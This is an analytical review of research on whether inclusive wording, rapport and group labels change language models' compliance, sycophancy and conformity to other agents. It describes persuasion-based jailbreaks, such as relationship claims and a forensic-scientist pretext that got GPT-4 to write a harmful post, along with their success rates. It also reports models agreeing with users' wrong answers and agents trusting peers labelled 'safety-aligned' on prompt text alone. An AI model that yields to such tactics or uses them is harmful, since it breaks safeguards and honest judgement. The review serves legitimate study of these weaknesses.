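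In a second experiment, the 40 techniques got Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer at least 92% of 50 requests. An attack could use every technique ten times, which allowed up to 400 attempts per request. Two early Claude models did not answer any of the requests within three rounds. These success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still worked on some models in 2025. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested the logical-appeal version on their six models that year, and it succeeded with between 31% and 73% of requests, depending on the model. The highest rate was on DeepSeek-R1, one of the newer models.

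Relationship claims look less important in a more recent experiment with automated attacks. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *PsychJail* that relationship and commitment tactics together accounted for 7.8% of successful attacks on one small open model and at most 2.5% on three other models. However, the attacking program chose its own tactics and never tried an appeal to loyalty.

Attackers can also invoke a history with the model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, lists references to past cooperation alongside praise and emotional appeals. In a common variation, the user claims the model has fulfilled the same request before. This is more like claiming a joint commitment than a shared identity, since it implies that refusing now would go back on something already settled.

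Claiming a good purpose can get a model to comply even when the user claims no bond with it. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 refuses a request for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour, then writes the post for a user who claims to be a forensic scientist working on prevention. The user does not say "we" or suggest any tie to the model, but does claim to be trying to keep people safe, an aim that a well-behaved assistant would share. The anti-censorship appeal also claims an aim of this kind. In both cases, the model may be responding more to an apparently good reason for helping than to any claim of a shared bond.

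Zeng and colleagues also tested having another model rephrase persuasive prompts before the target model received them. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 34% on Llama 2, but only from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. Paraphrasing changes the words but mostly keeps the meaning, so the prompts that still worked on GPT-4 probably depended more on what the user claimed than on the exact wording.

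## Does the word "we" matter apart from the relationship it implies?

Paraphrasing a prompt changes many words at once, so it cannot show the effect of any one of them. To find out whether "we" matters, researchers would have to change only the pronoun and count how often models comply. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, but several similar ones show that small changes of wording can affect how accurately a model solves problems, which of two instructions it follows, whether it accepts a user's mistake, and how positive its sentences sound.

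### "Let's think step by step"

The well-known prompt "Let's think step by step" contains an inclusive "we", since "let's" is short for "let us". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added this phrase to arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 17.7% of the problems right without the phrase and 78.7% with it. On the same problems, the researchers tried 16 phrases, half of which begin with "let's". The table shows some of the phrases.

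| Added phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| (nothing added) | 17.7% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |

Phrases with "let's" scored anywhere from 16.7% to 78.7%. The phrases that helped were those that encouraged the model to work through the problem before answering. "Let's count" sounds as companionable as "let's think", but it led the model to do something useless. The 16 phrases do not include "Think step by step", which would have been the matched control for "let's". But "First," has no pronoun and came within 1.4 percentage points of the top score, so little of the improvement can be due to "let's".

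Kojima and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, where the model's own words would normally go, and the model continued from there. In that position, "let's" reads more like someone thinking aloud than a request.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) has a closer comparison. It uses one model to write prompts and a second to test them, including on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Google's PaLM 2-L got 60.8% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems right with "Let's solve the problem" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", a difference of about four problems. Adding "together" made explicit the shared effort that "let's" only implies, but it made no detectable difference to the score.

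Cooperative wording also did worse in other results with the same model, but it does not seem to harm accuracy in general. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. The best prompts included "Break this down", which has no "let's" and scored 79.9%. But on another Google model, text-bison, a long invitation to work together, with an offer of hints, scored 64.4%, the same as "Let's think step by step".

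More likely, the models of that period were sensitive to wording for reasons that had little to do with meaning. In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a follow-up with smaller models, the best prompt the method found for Llama 2 7B was "The correlation is present". That sentence is no help with a maths problem, yet it scored 29.8%, against 24.3% for "Let's think step by step". On the largest Llama 2 model, it scored 28.0%, against 39.4% for "Let's think step by step". A five-point gap between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to their meaning.

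Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested the effects of grammar more systematically. They wrote 550 prompts in parallel sets that differed in one respect at a time, such as tense, active or passive voice, or the choice between a question, an order and a statement. Five models then used the prompts to classify film reviews, answer questions and judge whether one sentence followed from another. Questions and orders usually worked better than statements, but neither was consistently better than the other. So if models responded differently to "we need to finish the report" and "could you finish the report?", the reason might be that the first is a statement and the second a question, not the change of pronoun.

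Changing one modal verb could make a large difference to accuracy. On one set of reviews, the model OPT 30B averaged 82% accuracy on prompts with "may" and 66% on the same prompts with "might". A version of OPT 30B trained to follow instructions scored between 92% and 93% with either word. Leidinger and colleagues did not vary grammatical person, so they have no results for "we". But an experimenter who swapped pronouns on the original OPT 30B and found a 16-point effect could easily mistake the model's ordinary sensitivity to wording for a social response.

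"Let's think step by step" is less useful with newer models. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, already described it as less useful on GPT-4. Developers have since trained many models to reason before they answer, so the phrase mostly tells those models to do what they would do anyway. These models are also better for testing the effect of "let's", because any remaining benefit would be harder to attribute to the request for steps.

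### Friendly prefixes and conflicting instructions

Accuracy on maths problems doesn't measure compliance, which is hard to study with ordinary requests because models nearly always carry them out. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving models two harmless instructions that conflict. For example, a prompt might ask for a paragraph arguing that remote work improves team productivity, and then for one arguing that it reduces productivity, each without any opposing views. When nothing in the prompt favoured either instruction, the models tried to follow both in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

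The researchers then put a short social phrase, or prefix, before the second instruction and recorded how often the model followed only that instruction. They wrote 400 prefixes, averaging eight words, to represent 13 influence strategies, and combined each with 50 pairs of instructions. They used every pair in both orders so that a model's preference for one side of an argument would not affect the result. This produced 40,000 responses from each of five models that anyone can download. Another model sorted the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 they checked.

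The control was a prefix of lorem ipsum, a nonsense placeholder text, of similar length. One of the 13 strategies, "rapport, liking and trust", covers compliments and friendliness as well as unity, alliance building, shared values and appeals to loyalty. The table gives the share of responses that followed only the second instruction.

| Model | No prefix | Nonsense text | Rapport prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
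| Kimi K2 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 42% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2% | 42% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3% | 21% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 14% | 24% |

On the two Qwen models, the nonsense text alone raised the share from 2% to 42%, presumably because any text in that position draws attention to the instruction after it. The rapport prefixes raised it by 65 to 73 points on these models, which is only 24 to 33 points more than the nonsense text did. Averaged over all five models, the share was 52% with rapport prefixes and 26% with nonsense text.

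This is good evidence that friendly, relationship-based wording affects which instruction a model prioritizes, but much weaker evidence about "we". Geng and colleagues' example of a rapport prefix is "We've developed such a good working dynamic. Help me with:". Its "we" is inclusive, but the sentence also praises the model and claims a history of working together. They report results by strategy, not by pronoun, so the results do not show whether rapport prefixes with "we" did better than those without. They have released the full set, so anyone could sort the 30 or so rapport prefixes by pronoun, but the two groups would be small and would differ in many other words.

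The ranking of strategies gives some reason to doubt that shared identity is especially powerful. Reciprocity averaged 63% across the five models and false claims of authority over the model averaged 62%, while rapport scored about the same as pleas of distress and urgency. In the printed example of reciprocity, the user says "I've been patient and understanding with you", which presents the user as having given something and the model as owing something in return. Social proof, which tells the model that other assistants have done the task, scored 26%, no better than nonsense. The strategies ranked similarly across the models, though the ranking for the smallest, Mistral 7B, differed most from the others.

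A nonsense prefix is also an imperfect control for a sentence that ends in "Help me with:". Those three words mark the second instruction as the one the user wants, whether or not the prefix also claims a good working dynamic. Testing a prefix with only those words would show how much the claimed relationship added. The weak results for social proof suggest that a polite lead-in alone is not enough, since the printed example of that strategy ends with "Can you help me with:". But telling a model what other assistants do could have made it less likely to follow the second instruction, hiding a benefit from the lead-in.

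### "I believe" and "they believe"

Changing the grammatical person can have a measurable effect, at least between "I" and "they". In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and had the user begin each time with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time.

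In some versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. This made little difference to agreement, which varied by less than 5 points for six of the models and by about 7 for the other, Pythia 6.9B. The researchers then rewrote these prompts in the third person, so that "As an expert in abstract algebra, I..." became "An expert in abstract algebra..." and "I believe" became "they believe". Averaged over the seven models and three levels of expertise, agreement was 62% in the first person and 46% in the third. (These averages come from their full tables. Their text gives a slightly smaller gap, 13.6 points.)

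However, swapping "I" for "they" also changes whose opinion the model is given. "I believe" gives the opinion of the user, who will read the answer, while "they believe" gives the opinion of someone outside the conversation. Training a model to please its user could make it treat the two differently. The results for expertise fit this explanation. Qwen 2.5 agreed with an absent beginner 23% of the time and with an absent expert 34%, but it agreed slightly more with a user who claimed to be a beginner (43%) than with one who claimed to be an expert (40%). Expertise seems to have increased this model's agreement only when the opinion was not the user's own.

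Wang and colleagues also examined the internal processing of two of the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts with and without an opinion gave similar estimates in the early layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's wrong answer when it did. First-person and third-person wording had similar effects on the model's internal state until about layer 24, after which the first-person wording moved that state further from where it was with no opinion in the prompt. The internal states also grouped by pronoun much more than by level of expertise.

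The researchers tested whether these late layers cause the agreement by copying the internal state from a run without an opinion into a run with one. Agreement on the Llama model dropped by 36%, and copying in the other direction made the model choose the wrong answer more often. This is strong evidence that an opinion has its effect in the late layers. But the researchers did not swap states between prompts with "I" and prompts with "they". For the pronoun, they have shown only that the internal states differ, which is expected when both the text and the answers differ.

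None of the prompts said "we believe". That wording would be hard to interpret without more context, because "we" could mean the user and some colleagues, or the user and the model. If "we" excludes the model, the phrase might act like "I believe" with a little social proof added. If it includes the model, the phrase would attribute the mistake to the model too, and a model might be more willing to correct a belief that the user had wrongly attributed to it. These are guesses, but they predict opposite effects, so averaging over the two meanings could hide a real effect.

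### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Some studies vary "we" directly, but they measure the tone of the models' output. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". One "we" sentence began, "We are a group of talented young people". They collected about 2,000 sentences from each model and used an automatic classifier to label them positive, neutral or negative.

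Across all the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is. If 40% of a model's "they" sentences were positive, odds 93% higher would mean about 56% of its "we" sentences were positive. Models trained to follow instructions mostly showed smaller differences than models trained only to predict text, and larger models did not favour "we" more than smaller ones.

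People write this way too. In samples of the web text used to train models, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are". To test whether training text causes the pattern, Hu and colleagues trained some of the models further on tweets by supporters of the two main US parties. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher with "we", and the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher with "they". Afterwards, they were 361% and 550% higher. When the researchers repeated the training on one small model, GPT-2, without the positive tweets about "we" and the negative ones about "they", the bias fell to about its original level or below. Models seem to learn the association from how people write about their own groups and others.

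Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with chatbots. They searched two large public collections of these conversations for sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". In one collection, the odds of a positive sentence were higher after "We are" than after "They are", by 71% when ChatGPT was writing and by 117% when its users were. But people choose what to talk about, and a chatbot discussing a user's sports team will pick up some of the user's attitude. The experiments with sentence openings avoid this problem because they have no user.

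In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten Chinese models, collecting 297,600 responses. They tested the plain "we" and "they", as well as openings of the form "As X, we are..." for 240 social groups. Nearly all the models' responses were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they", but many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise a rate of 50% to just under 55%. The effects were again often weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind people give requests to.

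Mandarin also has two words for "they", a general plural and one used only for women, which sound the same but differ by one written character. In several models, the feminine form led to sentences that an automatic scorer rated as more toxic. A single character can therefore affect the tone of what follows, though this one also indicates that the people are women.

The completion studies do not measure compliance because their prompts do not ask the model for help. The "we" in them is not inclusive either, since there is no speaker to include the model. The model has to make up a group and write on its behalf. One small model continued with "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused to you", using the exclusive "we" of a company apologizing. The results are closer to those of Perdue and colleagues, who found that students preferred nonsense syllables that had appeared next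 to "we". A model with a similar association might respond more warmly to "we need to get this done" and still refuse the request.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, tried to locate this association inside four older open models (two sizes of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). Their 660 prompts described people with 165 identities, such as a profession, a religion or a political outlook. In one comparison, they kept the identity the same and changed only "we" or "us" to "they" or "them". When the models wrote longer continuations, of 30 tokens (words or parts of words), all four produced more positive text for the versions with "we".

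The researchers estimated how much each connection between the parts of a model contributed to this difference. The connections that seemed to matter most, together called a circuit, were a small fraction of the total and were mainly in the middle and later layers. The circuits for warmth towards "we" and hostility towards "they" partly overlapped, sharing 76% of their top connections in the smallest model and 33% in Llama 3.

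The circuits were also unstable. After Llama 2 was trained further on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the test prompts, only 2% of its top connections for "we" were the same as before. Interfering with the top 1% of connections reduced the measured bias by 3% to 36%, depending on the model, while interfering with the same number of random connections reduced it by 2% to 10%. Interfering with the top connections also damaged the models' general language ability. So these models do not seem to have a separate part for handling "we" that developers could switch off to make them immune to appeals from a shared group. Prama and colleagues did not test requests, so it is unknown whether these connections affect compliance.

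### How to test the pronoun alone

A direct test would compare requests that differ only in the pronoun and do not say who will do the work, such as "I need this report finished by Friday" and "We need this report finished by Friday". The two requests still differ in who needs the report, but that difference is part of what the pronoun means.

The "we" in the second sentence might still refer to the user's company. It would help to also test "You and I need this report finished by Friday" and "My team and I need this report finished by Friday". If "we" and "you and I" got the same compliance, and both got more than "I", the likely cause would be the claim that the model shares the need. If "we" got more compliance than "you and I", the word itself would seem to have an effect, since both phrases can refer to the same two parties. The bank advertisement that replaced "we" with "you and Wells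 Fargo" used the same approach with people.

Models must also follow the requests only some of the time, so that compliance can rise or fall with the pronoun. The conflicting instructions that Geng and colleagues used would work well, with the pronoun in the sentence that introduces the second instruction. With nonsense text in that position, models followed the second instruction and not the first 26% of the time on average, so a starting rate of about 25% is plausible. The grader should not see which pronoun the prompt used.

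Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a rise from 25% with "I" to 28% with "we". By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists. If every response is independent, the standard approximation for the number of responses needed in each arm (that is, for each version) is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

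Here, p₁ is 0.25 and p₂ is 0.28, while 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. This gives about 3,400 responses per arm. Detecting an effect as large as the sister effect in the Wharton study, from 23% to 45%, would require only about 70 per arm. Since one pronoun conveys much less than a family relationship, a study of "we" should probably plan for the smaller effect.

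However, responses are rarely independent because researchers reuse wordings, and another response to an old wording adds less information than a response to a new one. The usual correction is to multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses to each wording and ρ (rho) is how similar responses to the same wording are, from 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different wordings to 1 if they are identical.

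The margins of error that Geng and colleagues report for rapport prefixes allow for differences between the prefixes, so they can be used to estimate ρ roughly, at between about 0.05 and 0.20 depending on the model. At those values, 100 responses to one wording provide about as much information as 5 to 17 independent ones. The table shows how this affects the sample size.

| Responses per wording | Responses needed per arm | Different wordings per arm |
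|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 4,900–9,500 | 490–950 |
| 100 | 20,000–71,000 | 200–710 |
| 500 | 88,000–343,000 | 180–690 |

Going from 100 to 500 responses per wording makes the experiment almost five times as large but hardly reduces the number of wordings needed. Ten responses to each of several hundred wordings would be far more efficient. Repeats are useless if researchers turn off the randomness in a model's output, as Geng and colleagues did, because the same prompt should then give the same answer every time. They got their 100 responses to each prefix by using it with different instructions.

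These numbers are for two arms with unrelated wordings, and pairing the wordings should lower them. If each "we" request is paired with the same request using "I", whatever makes that request easy or hard affects both versions, and much of it cancels out in the comparison. The remaining variation is in the effect of the pronoun, which may help with one request and do nothing for another. If that effect averaged three points with a standard deviation of ten points across pairs, a study with 100 responses to each version would need about 120 pairs, or 12,000 responses per arm. With a standard deviation of five points, it would need about 56 pairs. Nobody has measured this variation for "we", so a small pilot study would have to come first.

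The test should also vary the relationship separately from the word. Half of the prompts could start by saying that the model has been working on the project with the user for a month, and the other half could leave this out. If "we" raised compliance by the same amount in both halves, its effect would not depend on a stated relationship. If "we" raised compliance only when the prompt mentioned the month of work, its effect on models would resemble its effect on Wells Fargo's customers. Comparing the two effects takes more data than measuring one. To detect a three-point difference between them, the researchers would need about 6,800 independent responses in each of the four conditions, or roughly 27,000 in all, and more if they reused wordings.

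## Do AI agents follow one another more when told they belong together?

An agent often sees messages and answers from other models as well as requests from a person. These models may be copies of it or come from a different developer, and the prompt may label them as members of its own group or another. Researchers have tested whether such labels change how much one model follows another. Most measured conformity, which means giving up one's own answer for the one most peers give. Conformity differs from compliance because nobody asks the model to do anything, but it is the closest behavior that researchers have studied in detail. Compared with unlabeled peers, small open models follow peers from their own group slightly more and peers from another group much less. The newest commercial models hardly reacted to a label alone in the one experiment that tried it, but that experiment measured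 generosity rather than conformity. None of these studies tested the effect of the word "we".

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. His participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted the experiment for 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks were a text version of the line test and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and logic.

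Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked each of these again in a new conversation, below a list of answers from seven peers who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The peers were scripted, so no other model took part. A response counted as conformity only if the model switched to the majority's answer.

With no group labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model which group it belonged to, and labeled each peer's answer with that peer's group. Conformity rose to 16.7% when the seven peers came from the model's in-group and fell to 7.6% when they came from the out-group.

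These averages combine three kinds of group. One version of the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and described other participants as members of either Group Blue or Group Green. Psychologists call this a minimal group because the division has no meaning. Another version described the model as an AI assistant, and other participants as either AI assistants or humans. The third named the model's family, such as Llama, and contrasted it with GPT models.

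| Groups | Wrong majority from the in-group | Wrong majority from the out-group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The two columns give the fairest comparison, because the prompts in each row differ only in the labels beside the peers' answers. The unlabelled prompt is a less closely matched control, since it also lacks the sentence about membership. The average gap between the columns is 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 11.5. The rise from 13.3% without labels to 16.7% with insider labels is much less certain, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.3 points. The evidence that outsider labels make the models follow their peers less is therefore stronger than the evidence that insider labels make them follow more.

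Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, makes the overall in-group effect look weaker than it is for the other models. It conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, more than twice as often as any other model, and conformed less under every label. Excluding this model, the in-group effect is about four percentage points for each kind of group.

Surprisingly, the meaningless colours produced the largest gap. Swapping blue and green made almost no difference, so a simple preference for blue does not explain it. But the models may have been matching words. If a prompt contains "Group Blue" twice in its instructions and seven times beside an answer, a model might favour that answer without treating the group as its own in any deeper sense. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such shallow association from something more like human group identification.

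The exception was a majority of seven humans, which models followed 11.8% of the time, not significantly less than the 13.3% for peers without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the models to take people's views seriously. A simpler explanation they give is that a model may assume unlabelled "participants" in a study are human anyway, in which case the label adds nothing. The models followed seven AI assistants more often than seven humans, so neither explanation means that they preferred humans.

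The pattern resembles the one in people but is much weaker. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which people answering publicly conformed 58% of the time with their own group and 8% with another group. The gap is 50 points, compared with nine for the models. Soffer and colleagues give 32% as the human rate without groups. That matches Asch's figure, so it may come from his experiments rather than from a control group in the 1990 study.

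### A correct ally can make things worse

In Asch's experiments with people, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one of the actors gave the right answer. AI models showed no such drop on average. With no group labels, replacing one of the seven peers with an ally who gave the correct answer changed their average conformity only from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, but five of the smaller ones conformed more.

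With group labels, the effect depended on which group the ally came from.

| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The model was more likely to give the wrong answer when one outsider correctly disagreed with six members of its own group than when nobody objected. In the version with humans, conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0% when one correct human disagreed with six wrong AI assistants. Soffer and colleagues call this behaviour non-rational.

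The model would still produce every result in the table if it simply favoured answers labelled with its own group and avoided those labelled with the other group. When the ally and the majority share a label, the label cannot help the model choose between their answers, so the ally would make little difference. Conformity would rise when an outsider gives the right answer, because the model would avoid that answer, and fall when the only insider gives it. This also fits the word-matching explanation, though the experiment does not test that explanation directly.

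*Truth or Tribe* (2026) gives each agent a persona, which is a richer identity than a colour. Each agent hears from one peer with a similar persona, treated as the in-group, and one with a dissimilar persona, treated as the out-group. According to Soffer and colleagues, agents in that study adopted wrong answers more often from the similar peer. Word matching is a less obvious explanation there because similar personas need not share any label, but personas also bring in opinions and expertise that an agent might have reasons to weigh.

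### Reasoning and safety labels

Soffer and colleagues repeated the experiment but told the agents to explain their reasoning before answering. Without labels, conformity fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, and neither average differed significantly from the 6.7% without labels. They conclude that reasoning suppresses most of the group effects.

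That conclusion is a little too strong. The difference between 8.1% and 5.6% is still statistically significant, as are the separate comparisons for colours and for model families. Only the gap between AI and human majorities disappeared. Reasoning therefore reduced the average effect of belonging to the same group from 9.1 points to 2.4, but did not remove it. It also fixed the worst effect of allies, so that a correct human facing six wrong AI assistants now reduced conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%.

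The researchers also tried labels about a peer's safety. One version divided the participants into "safety-aligned" and "unaligned" systems, and another into agents that had passed a safety audit and agents that had not. The models had no evidence for these labels beyond the prompt, and a safety audit has no bearing on whether an agent can answer a science question. Even so, when the prompt did not mention the model's own status, the models conformed 19.6% of the time to a wrong majority with the safety label and 6.2% of the time to one without it. The rise from 13.3% is about twice the rise caused by the in-group colour, while the fall is somewhat smaller than the fall caused by the out-group colour.

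The group effect persisted when the labels were about safety. Models that were themselves "unaligned" or "unaudited" followed a majority of the same kind 11.8% of the time, nearly twice the 6.2% for models with no stated status. But they followed a majority with the safety label even more often (18.9%), so a good label on the peers mattered more than a shared one. Conformity again rose when a correct peer without the safety label objected to a majority that had it, reaching 35.8% among models that also had the label. The models did all of these tests without step-by-step reasoning, which might reduce the effects. They seem to have based some of their trust on labels that anyone could have typed.

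### Do frontier models behave differently?

Models conform without group labels too, and earlier experiments found rates higher than 13.3%. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave 11 models 3,299 reasoning questions alongside six peers who all gave the same wrong answer. They measured how often a model answered wrongly with the peers present after answering correctly alone. Among the largest models from five families, the rate ranged from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B, with GPT-4o at 24.4%. In some families, the rate varied greatly with model size. For Qwen2, it was 95.3% with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 28.9% with 72 billion.

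Weng and colleagues also tested what happened when the peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds before agreeing on a wrong answer. The average rate for the five large models rose from 23.5% to 31.3%, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3 70B went from 14.7% to 44.4%, while Gemma 2 went down. Past accuracy is a better reason to follow someone than a colour is, and for some models it had a far larger effect than Soffer and colleagues found for any group label.

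Newer models still conform, but mostly when the majority's answer is reasonable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in ten sentences 100 times. One sentence was about the "____" destruction of the rainforest, for which GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". The researchers then asked the model to choose from options that included two plausible or implausible words, first on its own and then after several other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

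When ten participants chose a word other than the model's favourite that the model sometimes wrote itself, the model became 49 percentage points more likely to choose it. A single participant raised the likelihood by 22 points. For words that the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, ten participants raised it by 30 points. For words with a quite different meaning, they had no effect. All six models followed this pattern, but the effect for alternatives they sometimes wrote ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

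These figures are not comparable with the 13.3% from Soffer and colleagues, because the sentences have several acceptable answers, so choosing "ruthless" over "relentless" is not a mistake. But the two studies agree on one point, since Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them, where a wrong answer is also most likely to look plausible. A frontier model may resist an obviously wrong majority but still follow the majority on a close judgement, such as which of two software designs is better.

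Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, provides the nearest evidence on how frontier models respond to group labels, since Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not use labels and Soffer and colleagues did not test frontier models. Chen tested how 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models shared points. The models played in societies of eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names. In the simplest test, an agent with no history split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group, and could keep none for itself.

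Many models heavily favoured their own group. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own side 9.6 more points than the other side, out of a possible ten. When Chen let agents keep points instead of giving them away, the gap fell to 2.3. Three of the newest models barely reacted to the label in either version. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both sides almost the same number of points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured its own side by at most 0.4 points.

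Chen also replaced the word "group" with "team", the closest the experiment comes to an appeal to common membership. In the version where giving was free, this raised GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra from above nine points to the maximum of ten. GPT-6 Astra still split the points evenly.

Agents responded more to what they had seen their group do than to the label. After ten rounds in which agents favoured their own side, most models favoured their side much more, even when its members were strangers with the same label. When Chen wrote a false history in which an agent's group favoured the other side, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other side as well. GPT-6 Astra, which had ignored the label and its own real history, responded strongly to a scripted history of groups favouring themselves. An individual's record also outweighed the label for 11 of the 15 models, which preferred a generous outsider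 to a stingy member of their own group. The four smallest models sided with their group.

A label alone seems to affect the best models less than the smaller ones, while the reported behaviour of other agents still affects the best models. But three models from two developers are too few to generalise to all frontier models, and giving away points is not the same as following advice.

### Same group or same goal?

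Most experiments with labels test only shared group membership, not a shared goal. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary one and keep the other fixed.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, kept the goal fixed. They put 9 to 25 agents from several open model families into two voting games, one to agree on a leader and the other to agree on whom to remove. Everyone succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained anything from supporting its own kind. In each round, an agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others. The researchers measured how often the recipients voted the same way in the next round. This is one of the few studies that measure whether one agent follows another's message.

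When the agents could see each other's model family, they followed those with the same label more, and the group split into factions. When the researchers gave agents the wrong family names, the factions formed around the false names. Colours had a similar effect. Without labels, no factions formed in any of the 12 experiments. Labels reduced the average success rate from 96% to 81% and increased the amount of text the agents generated by 55%.

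So a common goal does not stop agents from dividing by label, even when the division makes them all worse off. But Del Giudice and colleagues gave every agent the common goal, so their results do not show whether, or how much, it increased cooperation.

Other experiments give agents something in common without a common goal. One prompt in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tells each agent how similar its decision-making is to the other agent's, based on a test both have taken, and that each is trying to maximise its own points. Such signals can lead agents to cooperate, possibly out of self-interest rather than loyalty. An agent that expects the other to reason as it does can also expect it to make the same choice, and each may earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

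*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that when two copies of a model both benefit from choosing the same action, knowing that they are copies helps some models coordinate. When the copies need to choose different actions, the same knowledge can make coordination harder, because it gives neither copy a reason to be the one that switches. The benefit also did not reliably extend to larger teams.

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models play American voters with long life stories and decide how much money to share with a member of their own party or the rival one. In a 2019 study of real people, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 85% more than they gave Republicans, and the simulated Democrats gave 82% more. "Framing" in the paper's title refers to the wording of a study's instructions.

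The researchers then combined features of two real studies, from 2014 and 2019. When they kept the 2014 study's simulated participants and date but used the 2019 instructions, the average bias towards the player's own party more than doubled. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. Across the simulations, changing the instructions had about three times as much effect as changing the year. This suggests that a group label has more influence when it is prominent and comes just before the decision. But neither set of instructions claimed a common goal, and the models were imitating voters, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant would act when it isn't playing a role.

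A proper test would compare four versions of a request from one agent to another: with a group label, with a shared-goal claim, with both and with neither. Researchers could then measure the effect of "We're both on the Blue team" separately from that of "we both need this build to pass", which none of these experiments allows.

### Rank, "we" and harmful requests

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) measured both pronouns and compliance in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They had models play 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous-chef. In some conversations, the pair worked together on a task and the researchers counted their pronouns. In others, one of the pair made a request from a standard collection of requests that models should refuse, and another model judged whether the listener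 complied at least partly.

| Model | "We", "us" and "our", junior speaker | "We", "us" and "our", senior speaker | Complied with junior | Complied with senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91% | 4.07% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
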